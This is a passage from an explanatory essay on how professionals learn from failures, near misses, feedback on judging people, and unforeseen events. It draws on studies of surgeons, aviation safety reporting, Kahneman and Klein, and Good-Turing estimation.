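| Surgeon's own patient died | +19% |
| Colleague's patient survived | No clear change |
| Colleague's patient died | −3.5% |

On average, surgeons did worse after their own failures. By these figures, it took about 24 successful operations to offset the decline in performance after one death. Surgeons did better after colleagues' failures, but the evidence for that is weaker and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

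KC and colleagues attribute the pattern to the way people protect their self-image. A surgeon whose patient dies tends to blame bad luck or the patient's condition, and so sees no reason to change anything. When a colleague's patient dies, the same surgeon tends to blame the colleague's technique and tries to avoid the same mistake. The records can't confirm this explanation because they don't include what the surgeons thought.

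Another explanation is that some surgeons gradually took on sicker patients. They would have had more deaths both earlier and later, whatever they had learned. KC and colleagues adjusted for recorded illnesses, but, as with the sepsis records, some signs may have gone unrecorded. A death might also shake a surgeon's confidence. (Harvard later concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which Gino denies.)

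Surgeons seemed to learn more from a failure if they already had many successes, or if their colleagues had also had failures. Someone who understands how an operation normally goes may be better able to see where it went wrong. If so, beginners learn the least from failure, even though they are the most likely to fail.

Taken at face value, the results suggest that surgeons can learn from the deaths of their colleagues' patients, so a whole department could learn from one death. But those patients still died, so the results don't show that surgeons can learn without any harm.

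Personal experience is an especially poor guide to rare harms. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* discusses experiments in which people choose repeatedly between options and see the results. One explanation is that people pick whatever worked best in the most similar past situations. They often rely on only a few such situations, so they tend to give rare losses too little weight. Suppose a shortcut causes an injury once in 100 uses, and a nurse judges it by the last 20. There is an 82% chance (0.99<sup>20</sup>) that none of those 20 caused an injury, in which case the shortcut will look safe.

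### Near misses and imagined accidents

Waiting for accidents is a slow way to learn in a safe industry. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) writes that each improvement in commercial aviation safety leaves fewer accidents to learn from.

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, describe two ways for organisations to learn from rare events. One is to study each event in detail. For example, investigators of the flight 587 crash learned about the rudder's design, a simulator exercise, classroom teaching and one pilot's habits from that one crash.

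The other way is to use events that almost happened, or to imagine ones that could have. For example, Waymo simulated the collisions its safety drivers had prevented.

A *near miss* is an error that happens to do no harm. It involves a real action and a real outcome, and it can reveal the same weakness as an accident. In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an ambiguous response from air traffic control. According to AOPA, a US pilots' association, another airline had already warned its own pilots about a similar near miss but hadn't told anyone else.

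So the information that might have prevented the crash existed before anyone died. The United States afterwards set up a national system for collecting reports of near misses. AOPA says hundreds of these reports have led to safety improvements, and points out that people are more willing to admit a mistake that did no harm.

People can disagree about what a near miss means, whereas an accident proves that the danger is real. If two aircraft pass too close together, one manager may conclude that the system nearly failed and another that its safeguards worked. AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, warns that it is surprisingly difficult to tell whether a near miss is a warning or a false alarm, even after an accident. A long series of near misses can convince people either that an accident is overdue or that one will never happen.

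Organisations may also be bad at using the information. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* (2022) reports on a survey and interviews with nurses and concludes that learning from near misses was much harder than expected. The study covers only one Chinese hospital and relies on people's memories. March and colleagues also wrote that the methods they had observed are not guaranteed to produce valid knowledge or better performance.

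### Dealing with people

Many of the occupations in which Shanteau found poor performance involve judging people. Besides psychiatrists and court judges, they include clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and people who select job candidates. People in all these occupations get plenty of practice on real cases.

Kahneman watched and interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt sure how each of them would perform. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but his feeling of certainty remained. Learning the real outcomes couldn't improve the predictions much if the interviews contained few useful clues.

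In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from their scores on a personality test. He then worked out a formula for each clinician that imitated how they weighed the scores. The formulas almost always diagnosed new patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated. Unlike the clinicians, each formula always gave the same answer for the same scores.

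By Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, calming a frightened patient or persuading a crew to change its plan should be easier to learn than predicting how people will behave. Feedback in conversation is often immediate, since most people can hear tension or tiredness in a familiar voice, and a trainee could practise with an actor. Kahneman and Klein did not test whether these skills are easier to learn; that is an inference from their theory.

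In the colonoscopy trial, beginners communicated better after feedback and lectures, which is some direct evidence that people can improve before they meet a patient. The trial didn't compare them with people who had learned to communicate by treating patients. Lee's argument that nobody can simulate people well is about training software, whereas a human trainee can practise with other humans.

Some conversations may be impossible to rehearse fully, such as telling parents that their child has died. An actor playing a parent can cry convincingly, but the doctor knows that the child isn't real. Whether this affects learning is a matter of opinion. Even if it does, the doctor needs to have a real conversation, which can be about a death the doctor didn't cause.

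### Situations nobody foresaw

A simulator can only contain events that its designers thought of or that appeared in their data. Live practice can include other events, which is a good reason to doubt that simulators can ever replace it completely. But even years of live practice may not include the unforeseen event. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat protection. Firefighters with years of experience with real fires could still have had no chance to learn how such a building would behave.

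We also can't reliably estimate from past experience how often such surprises will occur. Suppose engineers sort a robot's last 100,000 tasks into types and find 50 types that occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard method, divides 50 by 100,000 to give about a one in 2,000 chance that the next task will be of a type the robot has never encountered. If no type had occurred exactly once, the estimate would be zero, although the true chance might be one in a million or one in 200,000.

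Both those numbers are close to zero, but one danger is five times as common as the other. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can estimate this chance to within a small percentage of its true value for every possible pattern of events, however much data it has. Engineers also need to assume something about how the rare events are distributed. The result holds whether the record comes from a simulator or from live work.

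Experts still have some advantage in a new situation. Kahneman and Klein consider the ability to recognise that something is abnormal a mark of real expertise. The Dutch experiment suggests that varied practice can prepare pilots for a partly new emergency, but it found no sign that such practice helps with an unrelated one. Long experience of real danger may plausibly prepare people for completely new situations, but the support for this is mainly opinion.
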